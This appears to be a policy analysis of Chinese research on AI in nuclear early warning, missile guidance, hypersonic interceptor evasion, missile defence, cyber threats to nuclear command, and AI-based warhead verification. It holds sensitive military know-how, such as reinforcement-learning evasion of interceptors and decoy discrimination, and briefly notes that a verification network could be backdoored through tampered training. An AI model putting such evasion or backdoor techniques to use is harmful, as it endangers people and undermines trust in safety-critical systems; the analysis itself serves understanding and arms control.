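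The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* leaves out the passage on early warning counterstrike, though it still calls for high alert and fast launches. Cheng reads this as a sign that China does not want to commit to firing before impact. The omission could equally reflect secrecy, or an attempt to avoid publicly contradicting the foreign ministry.

### Where AI could enter

Nuclear warning takes a lot of data and labour. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts fear that commanders could receive more information than they can absorb, and hope that AI will screen the data, tell real warnings from false ones and so give leaders more time. The Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* had earlier found initial signs that the PLA was exploring AI for warning. It said that AI might make China more confident in its nuclear command system, but that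 adding complex, untested technology was risky.

AI could first help analyze infrared images from warning satellites, which detect forest fires, gas flares and sunlight on high cloud as well as rockets. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever a spot becomes bright enough, but a trained program can also examine how the spot changes. A large rocket moves along a smooth curve for a few minutes and goes dark when its engines stop. A fire stays where it is, and the glare of sunlight on cloud shifts slowly as the sun and satellite move.

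Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied false alarms in infrared satellites. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a 2019 study of objects in space whose radiation can trigger these alarms, and a 2020 review of ways to suppress them. Both belong at the "written about" level. Richter and Tom do not describe either as an AI system, so the two studies are better evidence of the problem than of an AI solution.

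There is more research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In nuclear warning, a program might use a satellite's measurement of exhaust heat and a ground radar's measurements of speed and echo shape to estimate how likely an object is to be a warhead. The state-owned missile company CASIC began work in 2015 on combining data from several radars and recognising targets with deep neural networks, according to Saalman. Studies from 2017 and 2018 used neural networks to recognise ballistic missiles from several measurements, and researchers linked to the missile test complex at Korla later designed a system to make recognition faster and more automatic. All of this is at the "written about" level in the public record. Korla also has a warning radar, but that does not show that the radar uses the design.

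AI could also help to predict where a missile will land. For an ordinary ballistic missile, this is mostly a physics calculation, because the missile coasts under gravity once its engines stop. But a 1 per cent error in the estimated speed of a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres moves the predicted landing point by more than 400 kilometres. An early estimate might therefore fail to show whether an American missile was heading for north-eastern China or North Korea. Glide vehicles are harder to predict because they can turn. The Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI to forecast their course, though such forecasts matter mainly for interception.

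Once the paths are known, a program could rank the incoming objects by when they will land and how important their targets are. Some Chinese scholars also foresee AI proposing responses for commanders to choose from. These are published ideas, and there is no public sign that the PLA has ordered such software for nuclear warning. In November 2020 the PLA reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform" from the company EverSec, but it was for detecting cyberattacks.

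Training AI for early warning is difficult because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers can use data from thousands of space launches and missile tests, but these usually involve one rocket, a known launch site and no attempt to deceive. They would have to simulate an attack by hundreds of missiles. One Chinese observer, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, warns that the shortage of good data could make AI unreliable in nuclear systems. Other Chinese experts worry that an enemy could plant forged video or audio of senior leaders for another country's intelligence analysts to find. A forged order to attack could lead analysts to believe a doubtful radar track.

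Better software cannot recover information that the sensors do not collect. A satellite may recognise a launch by the heat of the exhaust, but that heat does not show whether the warhead is nuclear. Cruise missiles and bombers are harder to detect and track, because they give off little heat compared with a large rocket and do not follow predictable paths. A writer in the Global Times argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile from a conventional one after launch, and that this might push a country to consider using nuclear weapons first. Richter and Tom think the PLA wants early warning of cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly so that it can shoot them down.

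### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Nuclear attacks are far rarer than warships, so even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one, or about once in three years. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are secret.

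Over ten million days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

The same result follows from a short rule:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Here the alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which raises odds of about 1 to 100,000 to only about 1 to 100.

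A second sensor with the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 990 again if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The odds that the attack is real are then nearly ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent. In the count of ten million days, both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks and would raise a false alarm on the same day only ten times.

A crisis can have the same effect on leaders without a second sensor. If they put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, a single alarm raises their estimate to about 91 per cent. But this confidence comes from their prior belief, and the sensor is no more accurate than before. If the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, the alarm is still 99 per cent likely to be false. A crisis can also increase false alarms, because both sides move forces, test equipment and perhaps fire conventional missiles. If false alarms become ten times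 as common, the leaders' estimate after an alarm should fall from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 1 per cent |
| Ordinary day, two independent sensors | 91 per cent |
| Ordinary day, two sensors that share 1 in 100 false alarms | 47 per cent |
| Ordinary day, two sensors that share 1 in 10 false alarms | 9 per cent |
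| Crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, one sensor | 91 per cent |
| The same crisis, with ten times as many false alarms | 50 per cent |

Sharing software can undo most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a satellite detects heat and a radar detects radio echoes, but one program interprets both. If a flaw in the program causes just 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms to appear in the radar's results as well, the chance that an alarm from both sensors is real drops from 91 per cent to 47 per cent. If 1 in 10 appear in both, the chance drops to 9 per cent, even though leaders would still see two sensors in agreement.

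Even without a bug, the satellite and radar programs could make the same mistakes. Engineers might train both on the same simulated attacks. Or a satellite alert might be used both to aim the radar and to make its program more likely to classify a faint echo as a missile. Aiming the radar this way is sensible, but if the alert also affects how the program classifies the echo, the radar is no longer an independent check.

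### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In the example, lowering it might raise detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent, so the system would miss a tenth as many attacks. But if false alarms rose to 1 per cent of days, or about one every three months, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

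*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) is a preliminary review of 904 Chinese texts on AI and autonomy from universities, military academies and weapons institutes. Most of the texts described modest improvements to existing equipment. According to Richter and Tom's summary of the study, Chinese technical writers seem to have been mainly concerned with preventing false negatives, or missed attacks, in contrast to American military analysts.

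China's small nuclear force is a reason for that priority. If China missed the start of an attack, it might lose most of its silos, while a country with thousands of warheads could still retaliate. Asked about this fear in the interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* (Gady, 2018), Saalman described it as the worry that China could not anticipate an attack or respond quickly enough, perhaps because of an enemy's new technology.

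The study is useful for understanding what engineers were trying to fix, but less so for understanding nuclear policy, because the texts covered many kinds of equipment and did not set rules for a nuclear launch. It is also eight years old. Saalman said in the interview that Chinese planners recognised the danger of false positives, particularly if an enemy fed false information into their systems. Saalman linked China's pursuit of quantum encryption partly to that fear. The journals Saalman surveyed contained relatively little about keeping a person in control.

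Requiring both sensors to agree would also raise the share of missed attacks, from 1 per cent to 2 in the example. An attacker could raise it much further by blinding the satellites or destroying a radar before launching, because the rule would then stop China from firing on a warning from the sensor that still worked. A country that mainly fears missed attacks may therefore prefer to act on any one reliable warning and accept more false alarms. Fear of falling behind in AI may also push a state to adopt launch on warning to protect its forces, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

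### What safeguards does China have?

Most of the published Chinese safeguards are technical. In 2021 three researchers proposed checking several radar scans before declaring a target. Their method predicts where a real object should appear next and draws a small area, called a gate, around that point. If later echoes fall inside the gate, the program raises its estimate of the probability that the target is real. If they do not, it treats the first echo as noise. If random noise had a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the gate on each scan, the chance of it doing so three times in a row would be one in a million. The extra scans take time, and the method works much less well against errors that persist from one scan to the next, such as a decoy or satellite misclassified as a warhead.

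Some Chinese writers have also discussed false alarms as a political danger. In July 2021 an expert in the PLA Daily cited incidents in 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. The article came out on the same day as the newspaper's warning about swarms and may well be the same piece. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's posture, although Zhou's stated target was American policy.

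The two incidents also show where AI might help or do harm. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as a missile launch. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the alert was false and reported a malfunction.

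A well-trained recognition program might have avoided the 1983 error, which came from misclassifying a real pattern of light recorded by the satellite. It would not have prevented the 1980 error, in which a faulty chip corrupted the data after it left the sensors. Officers caught that fault because they could check each sensor separately. If a program had given them only a single combined assessment, they would have found it much harder to recognize that the missiles existed only on the displays.

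Richter and Tom's main worry about China is that operators under pressure might accept a confident answer merged from several sensors without asking whether each sensor had detected the missile on its own. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. China has the satellites and radars to do the same, and the Department of War thinks the radars can probably corroborate satellite alerts. But Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule requiring both, because its researchers concentrate on speed and on merging data into a single answer. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI throughout nuclear command could create false confidence in the information leaders receive.

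The journal articles could plausibly reflect China's launch rules, but they are weak evidence of them. Engineers write about merging data as part of their job, and the officers who write launch procedures do not publish them. A system can also merge data for tracking and still show each sensor's result separately. Richter and Tom accept that no outsider can judge China's rules with high confidence.

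In November 2025 a publication of the PLA's National Defense University praised the director of an office at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This is another direct sign that the PLA values speed. Richter and Tom do not identify the measures, which might have been checks against an unauthorised launch or merely repeated passwords and paperwork. Either way, other officers can see that their superiors reward making the system faster.

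Richter and Tom suggest that Chinese work on separate AI programs for each type of sensor, with an officer comparing their results, would be better evidence of a safeguard. So would a rule that treats the merged result only as advice. They found few signs of either in Chinese journals. Separate programs would add almost no delay, because they can run at the same time. The main delay is the wait for the warhead to fly into radar range, which software can't shorten.

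## How does Chinese research apply AI to nuclear strike and missile defence?

Early warning might let China fire its missiles in time, but they would still have to get past American defences and reach their targets. Chinese researchers have studied how AI could help missiles evade interceptors and help China's own interceptors hit incoming missiles. Nearly all the public evidence comes from journal articles and simulations, and much of it concerns missiles that probably carry conventional warheads.

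### Which missiles are nuclear?

The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) assumes in its force table that roughly one-third of the missile's launchers have a nuclear mission. Some analysts think crews can swap the warhead even after loading the missile onto its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and people.

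In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-17 might carry nuclear warheads, but its later reports describe the missile only as conventional, and Kristensen and colleagues leave it out of their nuclear count. Saalman treats its glide vehicle as suitable for nuclear or conventional payloads. Kristensen and colleagues have the better case, since the Pentagon had little reason to drop the claim if it had good evidence.

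The DF-27 reportedly has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and can probably carry a glide vehicle. Analysts say it can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. However, China's intercontinental missiles already cover those distances with nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon's 2025 report lists the DF-27 among conventional missiles for attacking land targets and ships.

| Missile | Warhead | Public evidence of AI in its guidance |
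|---|---|---|
| DF-26 | Nuclear or conventional | Written about |
| DF-17 | Conventional; nuclear role unproven | Simulated, for glide vehicles in general |
| DF-27 | Reportedly either; perhaps conventional in practice | Simulated, for glide vehicles in general |
| DF-31 and DF-41 | Nuclear | Written about, for ballistic missiles in general |
| JL-3 (submarine-launched) | Nuclear | None in Saalman's survey |

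The body of Saalman's survey cites no evidence that the DF-26 or China's glide vehicles carry AI on board. Saalman writes there only that AI "has the potential" to improve guidance, navigation and the response to missile defences. The survey's summary is easy to misread as evidence that the missiles already use AI, because its list of AI uses includes the statement that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in them.

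### Finding the way and recognising the target

A long-range missile works out its position mainly by measuring its own acceleration from launch. Small measurement errors build up during the flight, so designers may add a second source of position data, such as satellite navigation or images of the stars or the ground. AI could help with ground images, because a trained program can match a camera or radar image to a stored map even if snow, smoke or new buildings have changed the scene.

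A further problem for a glide vehicle is that the air it flies through for much of its journey does not always push on it as expected. Chinese engineers have worked on this problem since at least 2017, when a study cited by Saalman estimated these forces with "pigeon-inspired optimization", a search method modelled on the way pigeons find their way home. The computer tries many possible values and gradually moves towards those that best fit the measurements. Unlike a neural network, it does not learn from examples.

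Target recognition matters most for conventional attacks on ships. A DF-26 fired at a moving aircraft carrier needs a final course correction, and Saalman suggests that AI pattern recognition would help the missile pick out the ship. A nuclear missile aimed at a city or an air base does not need to recognise its target, because the coordinates are known before launch and a large warhead makes up for a small miss.

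Precision would matter more for a small nuclear warhead. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons of less than 10 kilotons and that the DF-26 would suit them. The distance at which an explosion destroys a given building grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so for a 10-kiloton weapon that distance is less than a third of what it is for a 425-kiloton one. Better guidance could therefore make limited nuclear strikes more practical, although ordinary engineering may already make the DF-26 accurate enough.

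### Dodging interceptors

*PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (2026), by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, is the fullest recent account of Chinese work on evading interceptors. The institute explains that engineers program much of a glide vehicle's manoeuvring before flight. It is unclear how far the DF-17 and DF-27 can depart from that plan to avoid an interceptor. A pre-planned weave does not respond to an interceptor, but it may still defeat a defender who cannot predict it.

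The institute focuses on a 2022 article by researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which has close ties to the defence industry. They proposed using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network so that a glide vehicle could choose its manoeuvres in flight. Training of this kind rewards the program for getting past simulated interceptors and penalises it when one hits the vehicle. The program also has to learn when not to turn, because each turn reduces speed and height, and without an engine to restore them the vehicle could fall short of its target.

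This approach is attractive for a nuclear force because a program on board could change the missile's course without the signals from the ground that the United States considers too risky for its own nuclear missiles. Leaders would already have decided to fire, so the AI would not make that choice, but nobody on the ground could correct the program.

This work is done in simulation, which can leave out a great deal. If the simulator gives the program the exact position and speed of every interceptor, the program never learns to handle a late or mistaken detection. A real vehicle would need a sensor that could detect interceptors through the hot gas around it. The simulated interceptors may also follow one simple chasing rule, whereas American operators could fire several from different directions or hold one back, so success in simulation may not carry over to real defences.

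Flight tests would settle some of these questions, but they are expensive. To be 90 per cent confident that a guidance program works at least nine times in ten, engineers would need 22 successful flights in a row, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. China also cannot test against American interceptors. US intelligence assessed in February 2023 that a DF-27 glide vehicle had flown about 2,100 kilometres in 12 minutes. The test is strong evidence that the vehicle can fly, but not that it can react to an attack.

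The New York Times review of Chinese nuclear studies suggests that this interest has continued. According to Noude, some of the studies concern the Rocket Force, though it did not necessarily write them, and examine how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles evade enemy defences. Introducing the same review, Stanciuc says China is "testing" AI for this purpose, which could mean anything from running a computer model to flying a missile. Noude describes no test results, so although the studies are good evidence of interest, they are only weak evidence that China has a new capability.

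### Attacking in groups

Several missiles are harder to stop when they arrive together than when they arrive one at a time. A defender that can engage four missiles a minute may engage all eight if they arrive over two minutes, but only four if they arrive within one. Coordination could also let one vehicle observe the defences and warn the others, or let the group divide targets as a drone swarm does.

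Saalman traces Chinese research on "cooperative guidance and control" of hypersonic formations, and on algorithms inspired by bee colonies, back well over a decade. Much of the coordination does not need AI, because engineers can calculate launch times in advance so that missiles from different places arrive together. AI becomes useful if some of the missiles fail or meet unexpected defences and the rest have to adjust.

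Coordination would be much harder for hypersonic vehicles than it is for small drones. The hypersonic vehicles have only minutes to exchange data, hot gas can block their radio signals, and they cannot slow down to wait for one another.

Another Chinese team simulated an air battle at up to 11 times the speed of sound. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI simulates hypersonic air battle* (2023) reports that the researchers next planned to use AI to coordinate several vehicles in a "multi-wave, multi-task attack". However, they were studying piloted aircraft, not missiles. They linked their work to "strategic deterrence", but Chinese writers use that term for conventional as well as nuclear forces, so the article does not show that China plans to launch groups of nuclear glide vehicles.

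### Why American missile defence matters so much to China

Missile defences would matter most after an attack had destroyed much of China's force. CSIS estimated that such an attack in the 2030s would leave China with fewer than 30 working warheads.

Suppose 28 survive, and the United States fires four interceptors at each. If every interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, a warhead gets through one time in 16, and China lands fewer than two. If evasive manoeuvres cut the interceptors' chance to 30 per cent, the share that gets through is

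0.7⁴ = 0.24

and China lands nearly seven. Without the manoeuvres, it would need about 108 surviving warheads to achieve the same result against a defence with enough interceptors for all of them. Better guidance can therefore do some of the work of a larger arsenal.

The defence in this example is much larger than the one that exists. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads. It has long maintained that they are meant for a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and Kristensen and colleagues also note that the system is not intended to stop Chinese missiles. But Chinese planners have to consider the defences America might have when a missile designed today enters service. In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a far larger shield with interceptors in orbit, and ordered that it also protect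 the country from major powers.

Golden Dome cannot have prompted the Nanjing study, which appeared three years earlier. Warrior Maven's *China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles With AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid"*, which shares text with the Air Force institute's paper, acknowledges this but argues that the technique could help Chinese missiles evade the new shield. That seems plausible for interceptors that engage glide vehicles in the air, but the technique would do little against an orbital weapon that hit the rocket while its engines were still burning, before it released the vehicle.

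Chinese writers connect AI with missile defence more directly. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, summarises a Chinese view that AI would upset the nuclear balance by improving American warning, interception and searches for Chinese launchers. On this view, better searches would leave fewer warheads for the interceptors to stop. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the 2025 Shanghai publication that predicted more mobile Chinese nuclear forces also predicted that China would make them better at penetrating defences. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists "missile penetration" among the abilities its nuclear force needs.

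China also has ways to get past missile defences that do not depend on AI. Kristensen and colleagues give missile defence as one likely reason for China's new silos. The DF-5B can carry up to five warheads and the DF-41 up to three. In July 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that first travelled part of the way round the Earth in orbit, which could let it approach from a direction that American radars do not watch. It flew about 40,000 kilometres and came close to its target. Extra warheads and decoys are much easier to test than a neural network, so AI is more likely to add to these methods than to replace them.

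The Nanjing research may matter sooner in a conventional war than in a nuclear one. A DF-17 fired at an air base in Japan or a ship near Taiwan would face defences that already exist, and Chinese commanders could learn from each attack. China could later apply the techniques to nuclear missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has.

### Predicting where a glide vehicle will go

Because a glide vehicle can turn, the error in its predicted position grows quickly with time. If the vehicle accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second per second, about as strongly as gravity pulls on a falling stone, its distance from the original path is roughly

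½ × 10 × t²

where t is in seconds. The vehicle moves half a kilometre off the path in ten seconds, 18 kilometres in a minute and about 160 kilometres in three minutes. An interceptor launched towards the point first predicted would have no hope of reaching it.

In a 2022 article in the Chinese Journal of Astronautics, Zhang and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan described an AI that calculates a vehicle's most probable course in the last stage of its flight, according to Asia Times. A vehicle that has just turned left may be heading for a particular base or about to turn back. To judge which is more likely, such a program compares the pattern of the vehicle's turns so far with flights it has learned from.

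The Star's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic missiles* (2022), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reports a claim that the program could give an air defence system three minutes to respond. The Post's own version adds one measure of accuracy, which is that the missile stayed within a zone of 8 kilometres on average. The missile could cross that zone in as little as two seconds, according to the Post.

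If the 8 kilometres is the typical error three minutes ahead, the result is impressive compared with the 160 kilometres the vehicle could have moved. But many modern interceptors destroy a missile by colliding with it, so they have to come within about a metre. The prediction could get the interceptor to the right area, where it would have to find the vehicle with its own sensor and steer towards it. Neither newspaper figure measures how often interceptions succeed.

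The program's accuracy also depends on the flights it was trained on. The academy could use tracks from Chinese glide vehicles or from simulations, but an American vehicle might turn differently. An attacker who knew how such programs worked could also choose turns that looked like the start of a different route. Chinese researchers can train an evasion program and a prediction program against each other. This would improve both, but mainly against Chinese tactics.

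There is little public evidence of what followed. Saalman's 2026 survey still relies on the 2022 newspaper report for the academy's work and mentions no trial with a real interceptor. Predicting a glide vehicle's course remains at the "written about" level.

### Decoys and interceptors

Chinese researchers have tried using neural networks to recognise ballistic missiles, and these networks could also sort warheads from decoys. An attacker can release light decoys along with a warhead. Space has no air to slow a balloon decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A defender has to look for smaller differences, such as how an object spins, how fast it cools and how its radar echo changes.

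If a warhead travels with nine decoys and the defender has only four interceptors, choosing at random gives a 40 per cent chance of firing at the warhead. Now suppose a program correctly rejects seven of the decoys and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the warhead as a possible target. At most three objects remain, so the defender can fire at all of them, and the chance of firing at the warhead rises to 90 per cent. But an attacker can make the warhead look like a decoy by putting it inside a balloon, and a program trained on bare warheads may then reject it.

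Software can also decide which battery should fire at which missile, and an ordinary optimisation program can do this without AI. AI could help by speeding up the check between shots. Suppose ten missiles are incoming and each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of hitting. Firing two interceptors at once at every missile uses 20 and gives an 84 per cent chance of destroying each missile. If the defender fires one, checks the result and fires a second only at the missiles that survive, the chance is the same but the average use falls to 14. Faster checking could leave enough time for the second shot, but a false report that a missile had been destroyed would lead the defender to cancel a shot it needed.

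China's interceptors are much further along than its AI for missile defence. China has announced several interceptor tests since 2010, and in its September 2025 parade it showed two types designed for missile defence, the HQ-19 and HQ-29. Saalman cites a 2020 Chinese article on AI in air and space defence, but names no Chinese interceptor that uses AI to choose its target. Kristensen and colleagues think China's warning system might eventually support a more advanced missile defence. Even a good missile defence could not protect every Chinese city from a large American attack, but it might help silos and command posts survive long enough for China to retaliate.

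### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

Chinese authors also worry that AI will make it easier for an enemy to break into the computers and networks that carry nuclear warnings and commands, which could stop orders from reaching the forces. The Jamestown Foundation describes Chinese articles, mostly from 2020 and 2021, about malicious software that could rewrite itself to avoid detection and programs that could search automatically for weaknesses. The articles appeared before AI agents became widely able to do such work, so they may understate the danger.

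Chinese experts worry about cyber attacks on nuclear forces, citing reports that the Bush and Obama administrations used them to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme. An attacker could keep missiles in their silos without reaching the launch computers, by blocking a warning, delaying an order or putting false data into a maintenance system. Some Chinese writers also fear that terrorists or other outsiders could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each other.

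Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that a fast attack would be especially dangerous because leaders might not know who was responsible. They would have to work out whether a network had broken down or an enemy had disabled it, perhaps with missiles already on the way. The analysts thought this could increase pressure to use nuclear weapons, particularly in a country that launches on warning. Yuan also cites a concern in Chinese writings that an enemy could manipulate an AI system inside nuclear command and cause a mistaken decision to strike first.

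These warnings do not show that anyone can take over Chinese nuclear missiles. Militaries normally separate their most sensitive networks from the internet, so even a very capable program would first need a way in, such as an infected part or a person with access. China does not publish the details of its networks, and the warnings are mainly about what might happen.

AI can also help defenders by testing a network for weaknesses and spotting unusual activity. In 2021 an article in China's Journal of Intelligence recommended extra communication routes, defences designed for each facility, and network layouts that are harder for an enemy to map. As with warning sensors, the extra routes would add little protection if they all ran the same flawed software. Some Chinese writers therefore expect a long contest in which attackers and defenders both use AI to find weaknesses.

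### AI at the warhead laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's nuclear warheads. Saalman lists the academy's published AI research on generative AI, chemical materials, three-dimensional images of particles, and the clouds of debris that form in very fast collisions. The academy has also held meetings on AI in materials science, and many of its projects involve civilian universities.

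Engineers can run a detailed physics simulation many times, then train a neural network to predict its results. The network can try thousands of small variations in the time the full simulation takes to run one. This speed would appeal to weapons designers, who can no longer rely on full nuclear tests. Kristensen and colleagues note that China could avoid new tests by using a proven explosive package and advanced simulation. But a network is least reliable on designs unlike those it was trained on, and designers would most need to rely on it when developing a new warhead.

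This evidence doesn't prove that the academy uses AI to design weapons. The debris research could help protect satellites, and a program that predicts material properties may be just as useful in industry. Some of Saalman's evidence is indirect, including a recruitment page, a seminar announcement and a university's account of a visit. Researchers who publish openly with civilian partners are unlikely to be describing secret warhead work, although they could apply the same skills to it. American nuclear laboratories use OpenAI's models, and it would be surprising if a warhead laboratory ignored AI, but what the Chinese academy does with it in secret is unknown.

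The academy has also worked on nuclear arms control. In a 2001 concept study that did not use AI, Liu Suping and colleagues at its institute in Mianyang tested a way for inspectors to identify a warhead without learning its design. A detector measured gamma rays from simulated warheads, and software controlled by the inspected country hid the sensitive parts of the reading. The system could instead show only whether the object was a uranium weapon, a plutonium weapon or not nuclear. It identified the type correctly, but the researchers thought it had too many components and that the inspected country's control over the display could reduce trust.

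### Checking warheads under a treaty

A treaty that limited warheads would have to solve the same problem, because inspectors need to know that a warhead is real while its owner wants to keep the design secret. One solution is a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector makes a random choice in each round, and a cheat who cannot predict the choices will eventually fail a round. If a false warhead has a 50 per cent chance of passing each round, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten rounds and less than one in a million of passing 20.

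Earlier verification schemes compared each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing point out that the template could leak secrets and that the comparison works only for warheads of the same design. They proposed a neural network that needs no template.

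According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the researchers simulated millions of components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with lead or less enriched uranium, and trained the network to tell them apart by the neutrons that came out. A polythene wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detector would scramble the radiation pattern enough to hide the warhead's shape, but the network could still recognise the radiation. The Star reports "extremely high accuracy" on the simulated objects but gives no figure.

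The scheme faced three hurdles, according to The Star: training and testing the AI on sensitive nuclear data, convincing China's military that it would not leak secrets, and persuading other countries to accept it. The team had cleared only the first. The scheme therefore belongs at the simulated level, and real warheads could differ from the simulated ones in age, materials or background radiation.

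The claim that the 2025 scheme is the world's first should also be treated with caution. *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology Based on Physical Encryption* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already combined a physical method of hiding secrets with a simple form of machine learning, which labels a new measurement by finding the known examples most like it. The later scheme is more ambitious because it uses a deep network and aims to work across different designs.

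Lyu and colleagues want both countries to write, train and check the software together and then seal it. They criticise existing equipment because its complicated electronics could contain a back door. A neural network could contain one too, because someone who tampered with its training might teach it to accept any dummy with one unusual pattern. Inspectors could not find that rule by reading the network's millions of numbers. Training on real warhead data would also put the owner's secrets at risk, because the finished network might retain traces of them.

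Some Chinese scholars see a wider role for AI in arms control. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that suggested using AI to monitor nuclear facilities, and a 2022 article that argued it could make reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient. The warhead scheme could help inspectors confirm that an object in front of them was a warhead, but they would need other methods to find undeclared warheads.

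## Who would decide to launch, and what has China promised about human control?

In China, a few people at the top of the Communist Party decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Software that detects an attack or steers a warhead does not make that decision. Chinese officials have repeatedly said that humans must control military AI. Their clearest promise about nuclear weapons, made in November 2024, covers the decision to use them but not the warnings and advice that inform it.

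### From Beijing to the launch crew

The Central Military Commission has authority over China's nuclear weapons, and Xi, as its chairman, has the final say on military matters under what the Party calls the "chairman responsibility system". In a conventional campaign, a Rocket Force brigade would work under a joint command that also directs ships, aircraft and troops. In a nuclear campaign, the commission would "most likely" send orders straight to the launch units, according to a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute that Saalman cites. Bypassing the joint command would save time and leave fewer officers able to delay, alter or invent an order.

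The main headquarters is the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. Regional and service command posts are in hardened bunkers, on vehicles or in aircraft, so an attacker could not easily destroy them all. Warning data may take a different route from orders. According to the same report, joint regional command posts are expected to collect and analyse what the radars and satellites detect. Officers with no part in giving nuclear orders could therefore influence what leaders in Beijing believe about an attack.

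China publishes principles for its nuclear forces but very little about how its leaders would order their use. India, which is also secretive, announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. Nobody outside China can say with confidence whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need the agreement of the Central Military Commission or the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost group. The purges have made any such check weaker. Of the seven members named to the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career political officer, had not been removed or put under investigation by the end of January 2026.

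It is also unclear who would take over if an attack killed the leadership, and whether Chinese missiles have locks that open only with a code from Beijing. The answers matter most for submarines, which may be out of contact when a war begins. Secrecy has a military purpose, because an enemy who knew whose approval was required could try to kill those people first.

### Would the Party let a machine decide?

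Mao's rule that "the Party commands the gun" still governs the PLA. The Party pairs commanders with political commissars and stores most warheads apart from the missiles, and leaders this careful about control have reason not to trust a program they cannot question or punish. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyberspace governance cited by Saalman, adds a technical reason, warning that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make leaders doubt the system in an emergency.

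Distrust of officers could also make automation more attractive, since it would reduce reliance on people who might take bribes, join a faction or lose their nerve. PLA leaders already hope that AI will make up for weak judgement among their commanders. The fear of losing the leadership in a first strike is another reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send retaliatory orders even if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, sensors would look for nuclear explosions and broken communications, but a few officers in a deep bunker would still make the final decision. There is no public evidence of a Chinese equivalent.

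An early warning counterstrike would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide. They could save time by authorising officers in advance to fire, or by letting a machine fire, but either would mean giving up control. Using AI to check the warning and prepare the options looks safer, because the leaders would still give the order. This is probably the easiest way for AI to enter China's nuclear command, although that is inferred from how the Party works rather than confirmed by a Chinese document.

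### What China said from 2021 to 2025

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. China stated that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, but did not define "relevant". The treaty covers conventional arms, so the paper is weak evidence about nuclear policy either way.

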